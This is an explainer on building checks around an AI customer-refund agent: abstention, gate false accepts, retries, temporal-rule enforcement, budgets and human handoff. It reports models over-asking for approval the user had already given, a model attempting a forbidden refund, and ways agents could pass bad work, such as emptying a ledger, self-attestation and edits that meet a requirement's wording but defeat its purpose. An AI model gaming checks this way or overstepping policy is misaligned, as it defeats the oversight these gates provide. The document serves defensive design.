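Waiting adds to the cost of escalating a case. Saketos and colleagues show that the best threshold depends on how many cases are already in the queue. Suppose one employee finishes a case every ten minutes, and each ten minutes of waiting costs the shop $0.25 in goodwill. A case that joins behind 19 others takes 200 minutes to resolve, which adds $5 and brings the cost of escalation to $10. The threshold then drops to 0.90. The full calculation lowers it further, because each new case also delays later ones. In their simulations on mathematical and medical questions, taking the queue into account mattered most when the experts were slow.

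A shop that lowers its threshold on busy days can use only thresholds it has certified. In the audit these were 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, so the shop could go from 0.97 to 0.95 when the queue grows, but not to 0.90. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the software has to accept every answer once the queue is full. For payments, the customer should wait instead, as when a safety check times out.

### Pausing with a reason

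A case that arrives with only a low score gives the employee nothing to start from. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that an agent should instead pause when a specific condition for the next action is missing, name that condition, and take a defined step to resolve it. They call this informed abstention and distinguish three situations, which would look like this for the refund agent:

| What is missing | Example | What the agent does |
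|---|---|---|
| Information needed for the action | The customer has two orders for kettles | Asks the customer which one arrived cracked |
| Confirmation of a fact | The courier's record shows no delivery date | Checks once more, then passes the case on |
| Permission | The refund is above $200 | States the amount and reason, and asks an employee to approve it |

Only some of these pauses need an employee. The customer can answer the first question and the courier's system may contain the answer to the second, so the queue gets shorter even though the threshold stays the same. Like the check for a missing delivery date in the previous section, these pauses don't depend on a confidence score. Software in front of each tool compares the proposed call with a list of required fields, facts and approvals. This comparison addresses the weakness in Jev, which was often confident about acting when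 it should not have acted at all.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel and server administration. In 120 scenarios, something was missing and the agent should have stopped. In the other 24, the user had clearly approved the action. They compared a cautious instruction in the prompt with software checks in which a separate model judged whether the user had given permission. The table shows five of the models.

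| Model | Unsafe actions blocked, prompt only | Approved actions completed, prompt only | Unsafe actions blocked, software checks | Approved actions completed, software checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 4.2% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.5% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 91.7% |

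With only the cautious prompt, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 approved actions and Claude Opus 4.6 completed two. Both models kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The software checks blocked more unsafe actions than the prompt did for every model, and every model except Llama completed more approved actions with the checks.

Part of that second gain may come from the prompt, though, because only the agents in the runs with software checks were told not to ask again after the user had confirmed. There were also only 24 approved scenarios, so each one changes the result by more than four percentage points. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the results preliminary and attribute the ceiling of about 90% to agents that refused on their own before reaching a check. Some cases counted as not blocked were therefore harmless.

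Every time the software checks blocked an action, the message included the missing condition, because fixed code writes it. The experiment did not include reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people decide better when they see the reason. The shop could find out by showing employees the reason for a random half of its escalated cases, then comparing review times and how many planted errors they catch. It could test in the same way whether hiding the agent's proposed decision makes employees less likely to approve it out of habit.

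## How checks fail, and how the three constraints affect one another

Any gate described so far, whether a program or a model, can approve something it should have stopped, which engineers call a false accept. These mistakes are hard to notice because the log shows a completed case and nobody receives an error message. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for false accepts in their own published catalogue of 69 agent tasks, which range from balancing a ledger to checking contracts for required clauses.

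### Three ways to pass bad work

A limit can appear in a settings file and have no effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six such cases in their own system. In one, the software checked the time limits only between attempts. In another, the code allowed the handoff reserve to be exactly half of the time limit, although their proof requires it to be less than half. A test covered this case, but the developers had taken the expected result from the code, so the test confirmed the mistake. For every limit, they now ask which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. The shop needs a test for its $200 limit that sends a $201 refund to the payment gate and checks that the gate refuses it.

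A check can also pass because the thing it should examine is missing. The gate for the ledger task tested whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could finish the task by deleting all the transactions. The prompt forbade this, but no gate checked for it. The refund agent's verbatim check has the same weakness if it only tests whether every quotation occurs in the policy, because a message without quotations passes. The gate must first require a quotation for each reason.

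Bhardwaj and colleagues report 47 defects in gates that had passed review. In 34 cases the gate accepted bad work, 14 of them after a partial repair. In 11 it reported that it could not judge work it should have rejected, and in two it rejected good work.

One of these gates was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from the abbreviations in a file of known law reports, the series in which courts' decisions appear. When the researchers gave it an invented case, "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", the gate let it through. The file did not contain that series, so the pattern did not match the citation and the gate never checked it. Invented cases are more likely than real ones to name an unfamiliar series, so a gate built this way is more likely to miss them.

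The third defect is self-attestation, in which a check takes its answer from the party it judges. The software required every passing verdict to include a reason, and it tested for one by calling the reason's own function. A gate could supply an empty reason whose function returned some text, and the verdict passed. Bhardwaj and colleagues advise, "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself". So the shop's payment gate should read the price of the kettle from the order database, even if the agent has stated it.

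### Planting defects without looking at the gates

If the author of a gate also writes the bad examples used to test it, they will mostly contain mistakes the author already thought of. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore had a program create the bad examples by damaging finished work that the gate had accepted, for example by emptying a file or replacing its contents with filler. A separate test inspected the program's code and failed if the code imported a gate, read a gate's source, treated any task differently by name, or started another program. The type of damage determined whether an example counted as bad, so no gate's verdict could influence the label.

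Such a program can't plant a defect that requires understanding the task. For ten of the tasks, the researchers therefore showed agents from five different products the purpose of the task and the finished work, but not the gate, and asked for changes that met the wording of the requirement but defeated its purpose. One change kept the heading of a contract clause and reversed the obligation underneath. These changes exposed another 16 faults in the gates.

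After the repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 bad examples, 171 from the program and 38 from the agents. With no failures in n trials, the formula that Bhardwaj and colleagues use puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

which is 1.8% for n = 209. The gates also accepted all 62 examples with harmless changes, so they had not reached zero by rejecting everything.

But the same examples had guided the repairs. For a fairer test, the researchers left the gates unchanged and planted a new type of defect, which kept the structure of the work but removed its content. A contract kept its headings with no text under them, and a program kept its functions but they did nothing. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such examples (23.3%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 35%). Three of the 14 came from gates that accepted contracts with empty clauses, a fault the researchers had already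 repaired in a similar gate but had not checked for in the others.

The count was originally 21 of 67, but inspection showed that seven of the examples were not bad. One task required that no test contain a fixed waiting time, and emptying the tests had removed the waiting times too, which met the requirement. Labels therefore need checking against the requirement even when they don't depend on the gate.

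A published pass rate therefore describes one version of a gate tested on one set of defects. Before relying on it, a buyer should check whether the developers used the same defects to improve the gate, and how many cases they excluded. At an earlier stage of this work, the gates returned "cannot judge" for 84 of 233 examples, and the pass rate looked perfect because it was calculated only on the rest. The shop can test its own gates by altering approved refund cases, perhaps swapping the order number one month and changing the delivery date the next. Adding more examples of a defect the gates already catch would narrow the interval without revealing anything new.

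### How retries weaken a gate

The 1.8% applies to one check. Retries raise the risk, just as they raise the chance that a wrong decision eventually gets a passing confidence score. When every attempt is bad and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that a bad answer passes within m attempts is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

where α is the false-accept rate for a single attempt.

| Attempts allowed | α = 1.8% | α = 23.3% |
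|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 54.9% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 16.6% | 93.0% |

The risk of a false accept is highest on tasks the agent can't do, because every attempt is bad. This happens, for example, when a customer has no valid claim and the agent keeps proposing a refund. If each attempt instead has an even chance of being good and the gate accepts all good work, a run of up to ten attempts ends in a false accept only about 1.8% of the time, because a good answer usually ends the run first.

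The errors may not be independent either. A fixed program returns the same result for the same answer, so resending a rejected message unchanged doesn't help. But an agent that reads why the gate rejected its work can change the part that failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the false-accept rate may therefore rise with each attempt, but they have not yet measured this. Until the shop has measured it for its own agent, one retry is a sensible limit for messages that promise money.

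### A model judge with only a veto

A model judge is much less predictable than a program that compares text, but adding one doesn't increase false accepts if it can only block messages. When a message needs approval from both the verbatim check and the judge, the verbatim check still stops every bad message it would have stopped alone, however poor the judge is.

When a message needs approval from both the verbatim check and the judge, an attacker who plants text to fool the judge still can't send anything the verbatim check would reject. The judge can still block good messages, however, and an attacker could use it to stop every refund. If either approval were enough, fooling the judge would bypass the verbatim check. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software does not allow gates to be combined that way.

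The proof covers a single answer, and retries can undo the benefit. Suppose the agent writes a good message, the judge wrongly vetoes it, and the agent's second message is bad but passes both checks. Without the judge, the good message would have gone out. The shop keeps the guarantee if it sends vetoed cases to an employee instead of back to the agent.

### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules concern the sequence of an agent's actions, such as "no refund before the agent has read the policy". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present AGENT-C, a system that enforces such rules on tool calls. The shop's rule might look like this:

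Before(refund(order = o), True, read(document = d), d == "refund policy")

It requires that, before any call to the refund tool, the agent has called the reading tool on the refund policy. The word "True" means that the rule applies to every refund. AGENT-C enforces it as follows:

1. It keeps a record of every tool call, with the inputs, the result, and any facts from the shop's databases that the rules need.
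2. When the agent proposes a call, AGENT-C adds it to a copy of the record and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas.
3. A solver tests whether the run could still end with every rule satisfied. If it could, the call goes ahead.
4. If not, AGENT-C discards the call before it takes effect, and the model generates another.
5. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message.

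A rule can also refer to the result of an earlier call. This matters here because the reading tool might return an empty page, and a rule that checks only whether the call was made would still pass. Even a rule that requires text in the result shows only that the policy reached the prompt, and the agent may still misread it.

Other rules compare a tool call with the shop's records. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, which the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money there, even though the policy was in its prompt. With AGENT-C, which looks up the original payment method, the agent refused and passed the case to an employee.

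AGENT-C also has a rule type called After, as in "after a refund, send a confirmation". AGENT-C has to allow the refund, since the confirmation could still follow. If the agent then tries to finish without sending one, AGENT-C ends the run in an error state. It can't make the agent send the confirmation, and Schneider found the same limit for all monitors of this kind.

Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays the customer. For each setting, they also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. The table shows the retail results. With AGENT-C, every model followed the rules in all tasks, and no model completed a forbidden task.

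| Model | Followed the rules, no guard | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, AGENT-C | Forbidden tasks completed, no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 13.7% |

AGENT-C's perfect score for following rules is expected, since it blocks any call that would break one. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, but part of it arises because a task counted as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. An unguarded agent that solved the customer's problem but broke a rule got no credit. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, a simpler rule-based guard called AgentSpec completed slightly more tasks than AGENT-C (38.7% compared with 35.8%), though it let the agent break rules in about a fifth of the runs. Newer versions have since replaced Claude Sonnet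 4.5 and GPT-5.

The checks also take time and tokens. With a guard, Qwen3-32B took 44% longer per ordinary task. When AGENT-C runs alongside the model, it can discard just the faulty part of a call, but with a hosted model it has to resend the whole prompt. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, resending the prompt used 31% more input tokens on retail tasks and 68% more on airline tasks. Each rejected call would count towards the refund agent's $1.00 limit.

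### One refund through all three constraints

A customer reports that a $64 kettle arrived cracked and attaches a long document. As in the earlier example without caching, each full call to the model therefore costs $0.15 and needs a reservation of $0.18. The shop holds back $0.18 for a handoff note, which leaves $0.82 for everything else. The support judge reads only the policy and the message, so it costs about a cent.

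| Step | Cost | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the order | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| It reads the refund policy | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| It reads the delivery record | $0.15 | $0.45 |
| It proposes a refund and writes the message | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| A program looks for the quoted clause in the policy | $0 | $0.60 |
| A model judges whether the clause supports the message | $0.01 | $0.61 |
| A separate call scores the whole decision | $0.15 | $0.76 |
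| A program checks the score, the amount and the order of the steps, then pays | $0 | $0.76 |

Here the work costs $0.60 and checking it costs $0.16. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of software development with agents, proposes tracking the ratio of checking cost to work cost under the name "Verification Tax". In this case it is 27%. If the score is too low and an employee reviews the case for $5, the ratio rises to about 860%, excluding the cost of the handoff note. Bhati warns against simply minimising the ratio, because a team can lower it by skipping checks.

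Suppose the judge rejects the message and the shop lets the agent rewrite it once. The rewrite and the second judgement bring the total to $0.77. The scoring call would raise it to $0.95, which exceeds the $0.82 available, so the gate blocks the call. The message may now be well grounded, but the agent can't act alone because the decision has no confidence score. The handoff note brings the total cost of the case to $0.92.

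The shop can prevent this by setting aside money for the checks at the start, as it does for the handoff. The judge and the scoring call together need $0.19, which leaves $0.63 for the agent's own work. That is just enough for the four calls in the table but not for a rewrite, so a rejected message goes straight to an employee, at a total cost of $0.76 including the note.

A higher cap might be even better. A rewrite and a second judgement cost $0.16, while a review costs $5, so allowing both saves money if they avoid a review in more than about 3% of the cases where the judge rejects the first message. Bhati argues that an agent's freedom to act should depend on money, risk and human attention together. A shop that considers only its computing bill may spend much more on employees than it saves on computing.

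### What one constraint hides from another

A tight budget can make a wrong decision look well supported. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to refund a sale item, and it stops after the first page of the policy to save money. The exclusion for sale goods is on the second page. The agent can still quote a genuine clause on refunds, and a judge given the same page will approve the decision. The confidence score may also be high, because nothing in the prompt suggests an exclusion. None of these checks can catch the error, because they cover only what the agent read.

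An ordering rule can make the agent read the necessary documents before it pays a refund, if the shop lists the documents that every refund requires. The payment gate would refuse the refund until the agent had opened the delivery record and both pages of the policy. If the budget doesn't cover the required reading, the agent should hand the case over without deciding it. The shop should also recertify its confidence threshold after lowering the spending cap, because the old certificate was based on cases in which the agent had read more.

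Of the three constraints, only the confidence rule can automatically stop a well-grounded refund for the wrong kettle, so its score has to cover the whole decision. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) shows why with voice assistants, which must work out whether someone is speaking to them, who it is, and what the person said. If the assistant is 95% confident of each and the errors are independent, it is only about 86% confident of all three together. The refund agent also has three things to get right: the order, the clause and whether the photo shows the right kettle. A score of 0.95 on each doesn't show that the decision meets the 95% rule.

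Stopping a run at the wrong moment can itself cause harm. Suppose the agent pays the $64 and then needs another model call to write the confirmation, but the budget has run out. The customer has the money, but the order still appears open, so an employee may pay again. The agent should therefore make all its model calls before the payment. Ordinary code can then pay, update the order and send the approved message.

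A crash could still interrupt that code. The code should therefore record the payment attempt before sending it, as in Zhu and Wang's ledger, so that whoever resumes the task can find out what happened. This record can't depend on the agent's handoff note, because an emergency stop leaves no time to write one.

### In what order to check

If every refusal ends the case, the order of the checks affects their total cost but not which refunds pass all of them. Suppose that, out of 100 proposed decisions, the verbatim check stops 10 and the judge stops 15 of the remaining 90. The shop then pays $12.15 for 90 judgements and 75 scores. Scoring all 100 first would cost $15.00 before any other check ran. Free checks should therefore come first, including the tests for a missing delivery date or an amount above $200.

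When decisions are rewritten, the order of the checks also affects safety. A score for the first version of a decision is weak evidence about the second, so the scoring call has to come after the last change. The budget check can't have a fixed place in the order because it must run before every paid call, including calls to the judge. The payment gate should also look up the customer's order again just before it pays, since an employee may have already refunded the customer.

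### What each refusal should trigger

A gate that returns only "pass" or "fail" leaves the software to guess what to do next. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a third verdict for cases in which the gate could not judge at all. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, they ask who was responsible for the faulty file. If the agent's message is empty or unreadable, the gate rejects it and the agent can try again. If the gate can't open the shop's own policy file, no new attempt by the agent will help, and the run should stop. The shop could apply the same reasoning to its other refusals:

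| Refusal | Response |
|---|---|
| The quotation doesn't match the policy | Let the agent correct it once |
| The gate can't open the policy file | Stop and alert the operator |
| The agent skipped a required step | Let the agent carry it out, if the budget allows |
| The judge finds no support for the message | Hand over, with the claim and the clause |
| The customer hasn't said which order is meant | Ask the customer |
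| The confidence score is too low | Hand over, without asking for a new score |
| The next call doesn't fit the budget | Write the handoff note and hand over |
| Someone presses the emergency stop | Stop at once |

The agent may get the same refusal again after responding to it. Bhati recommends stopping or escalating when repeated attempts make no progress, so the shop should allow each correction only once and count all corrections against the same budget.

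Sometimes an agent only needs to ask an employee a short question, not hand over the whole task. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents who work together, treats the two separately. In its example, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends a colleague a question with a list of possible answers, and continues with a default if nobody replies in time. A default is convenient for a delivery note, but for a refund the default should always be to hold the payment.

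### One rule for calling a person

The conditions for involving an employee can be combined into one rule. *A2H* (2026), a protocol for contact between agents and people, has an agent call a person if any of these is true:

- Its confidence in the next action is below a set threshold.
- The action has irreversible effects, such as deleting a database or transferring funds.
- The agent is stuck in a loop or has used up its permitted number of steps.

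The request then includes the reason, what has happened so far, and what the person needs to do. A step limit is a poor substitute for a dollar limit, so the shop would add excess cost to the third condition.

The second condition, applied literally, would send every approved refund to an employee, because each one transfers funds. The confidence threshold would then have no effect on payments. The shop could exempt refunds up to $200 and accept that some wrong payments will be permanent. It could also hold each small refund for a few hours, during which an employee or a later check can still cancel it.
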